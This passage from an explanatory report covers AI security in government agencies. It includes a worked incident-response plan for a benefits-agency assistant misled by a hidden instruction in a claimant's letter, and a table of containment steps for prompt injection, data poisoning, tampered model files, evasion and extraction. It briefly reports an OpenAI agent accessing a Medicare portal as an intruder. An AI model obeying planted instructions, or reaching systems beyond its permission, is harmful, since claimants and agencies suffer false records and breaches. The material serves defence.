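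At the benefits agency, that memory might contain part of a claimant's file. Australia's rule on model formats that cannot run code (ISM-2072) would not help, because the fault is in the program that reads the model file. The ordinary remedies are to install a corrected version of the program and keep the server off the public internet. The attacker would treat any other badly written server the same way, because the attack does not depend on the model's judgement.

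### Ordinary failures and manipulated outputs

Most known weaknesses are missing ordinary controls. Auditors found incomplete inventories and unapproved systems, and scanners found servers that required no login. But nobody has a reliable count of how often attackers exploit each kind of weakness. In his review of publications up to January 2024, Garraghan found few empirical studies of AI flaws that attackers had exploited in working systems. Many of the recommendations he collected came from a small number of sources.

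The best-documented attacks on a model used by government are attempts to fool ID.me's face checks with masks, photographs and deepfakes. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, but it has no known victims.

Incident records probably understate attacks on models. A break-in may leave an unfamiliar login or a large transfer of data, but a manipulated model returns a score or summary that looks normal. Suppose, as an invented example, that in one year attackers break into 20 systems through ordinary weaknesses and manipulate 100 model outputs. If staff discover half of the break-ins and 2% of the manipulations, they record ten break-ins and two manipulations. Ordinary weaknesses then account for five-sixths of recorded incidents but only one-sixth of actual ones. A department that cannot trace AI-written notes would discover few of the manipulations.

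Publicity, on the other hand, can exaggerate the threat from AI-specific attacks. A new way to trick a chatbot makes a better news story than a forgotten password, and many companies that publish research on AI attacks also sell defences against them.

The benefits agency could measure its discovery rate by planting test letters in fictional cases. If 50 letters change a record and staff notice five, the discovery rate is about 10%. Three discoveries in real cases would then suggest about 30 successful attacks. This estimate is rough because real attackers may hide their work better than the testers do.

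#### Australia's advice to fix the basics first

In 2026 the Australian government told its agencies to fix long-neglected security basics before buying advanced AI for cyber defence. The mandatory advisory, reported in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, warns that AI is cutting the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation from days to hours. It directs agencies to the Essential Eight and the Information Security Manual. The national audit office has previously criticised agencies for falling short on patching and securing applications.

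The advisory concerns attackers who use AI against any kind of system, but its order of priorities also suits an agency that runs AI. If attackers can exploit a flaw like the one in Ollama within 12 hours, an agency that patches every two weeks may be exposed for 13 days. Taking the server off the internet protects it from outsiders during that time. If the server stays open to the internet, an expensive prompt injection filter adds little protection, because an intruder may be able to bypass it and query the model directly.

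Basic security measures will not stop a claimant's letter from misleading the assistant, but the advisory leaves agencies free to add controls on AI agents. The Information Security Manual contains both. The sensible order is to secure the server and its accounts first, and to prevent the assistant from changing records until the controls on agents are in place.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal. The AI was the intruder and a government website was the target, so the case is relevant to how agencies keep intruders out, but it is not evidence of how easily somebody could manipulate an agency's own model.

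### Responding to a manipulated model

A manipulated model is harder to deal with than a stolen password, which the security team can cancel. The attack may sit in a document that the agency has to keep, and the same input may produce a different output next time. Jennifer Franks of GAO recommends continuous monitoring and audit logs to detect and respond to unexpected AI behaviour, according to MeriTalk.

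Suppose a caseworker finds an income marked as verified although the payslip shows twice the declared amount. The benefits agency could respond as follows:

1. Restrict the tools. The security team switches off every function that lets the assistant change records, and caseworkers make changes by hand. The team may have to suspend summaries as well, since a hidden instruction can distort those.
2. Revoke credentials. The team cancels the assistant's tokens and keys, along with any others that the assistant could read. Services that do not consult the policy decision point will accept a cancelled token until it expires.
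3. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone restarts or rebuilds the system, the team copies the model's full input, the documents it retrieved, its outputs and tool calls, and the versions of the model and software. It also suspends automatic deletion, because Australia's rule on removed chat sessions could otherwise erase the prompts.
4. Find other affected cases. If the assistant changed 3,000 records in the past month and the logs place the letter in its input for four of those changes, investigators can start with four. Without a log of retrieved documents, they would have to start with 3,000. They also search the document store for similar wording.
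5. Roll back the damage. Staff reverse the false changes one at a time, because restoring the whole database would erase caseworkers' genuine work. They stop any payments that depended on those changes and remove the letter from the search index, while keeping the original.
6. Test the repair. Engineers run the letter through the repaired assistant many times. If the attack used to succeed 5% of the time, ten runs without a failure would happen 60% of the time even if the repair had done nothing. It takes 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.
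7. Return to the authorising officer, who decides whether the assistant gets its tools back.

The first three steps should happen within minutes. Replacing the credentials alone would not solve the problem, because the assistant would read the same letter again with the new ones. The agency should be slow to accuse the claimant, since her employer or someone else may have put the instruction in the letter.

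Other attacks need a different response.

| Attack | How to contain it | What to restore | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Disable tools that change records; withhold the document | Records that the assistant changed | The full input, with retrieved documents |
| Data poisoning | Stop retraining; send more cases to investigators | A model from before the poisoning | Training data and verdicts for each version |
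| Tampered model file | Withdraw the model; revoke the keys that could replace it | A file that matches the approved hash | The altered file and the storage logs |
| Evasion | Send similar applications to investigators | Decisions on the false claims | Original applications and scores |
| Model extraction | Suspend the accounts involved | Nothing; the attacker already has the copy | The history of queries |

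Rolling back a poisoned classifier is difficult because the previous version may be poisoned too. If a fraud ring influenced the last two rounds of retraining, the agency would have to go back two versions, so it needs to keep several old models and their training data. The restored model will also make more mistakes on recent applications, because its training data predates legitimate changes such as new employers or higher rents.

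Restoring the model also leaves the poisoned version's decisions in place. If the agency decides 200,000 applications a year and retrains every three months, that version will have scored about 50,000 of them. Staff can run those applications through the restored model and review the ones where the two versions disagree. The review should include people the poisoned model wrongly sent to an investigator as well as claims it wrongly let through.

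Staff need an easy way to report suspected problems, because a caseworker may notice a strange summary before monitoring software does. After the inspectors' preliminary warning in January 2026, VA worked with the Defense Health Agency so that staff could report AI-related events through the existing patient-safety system.
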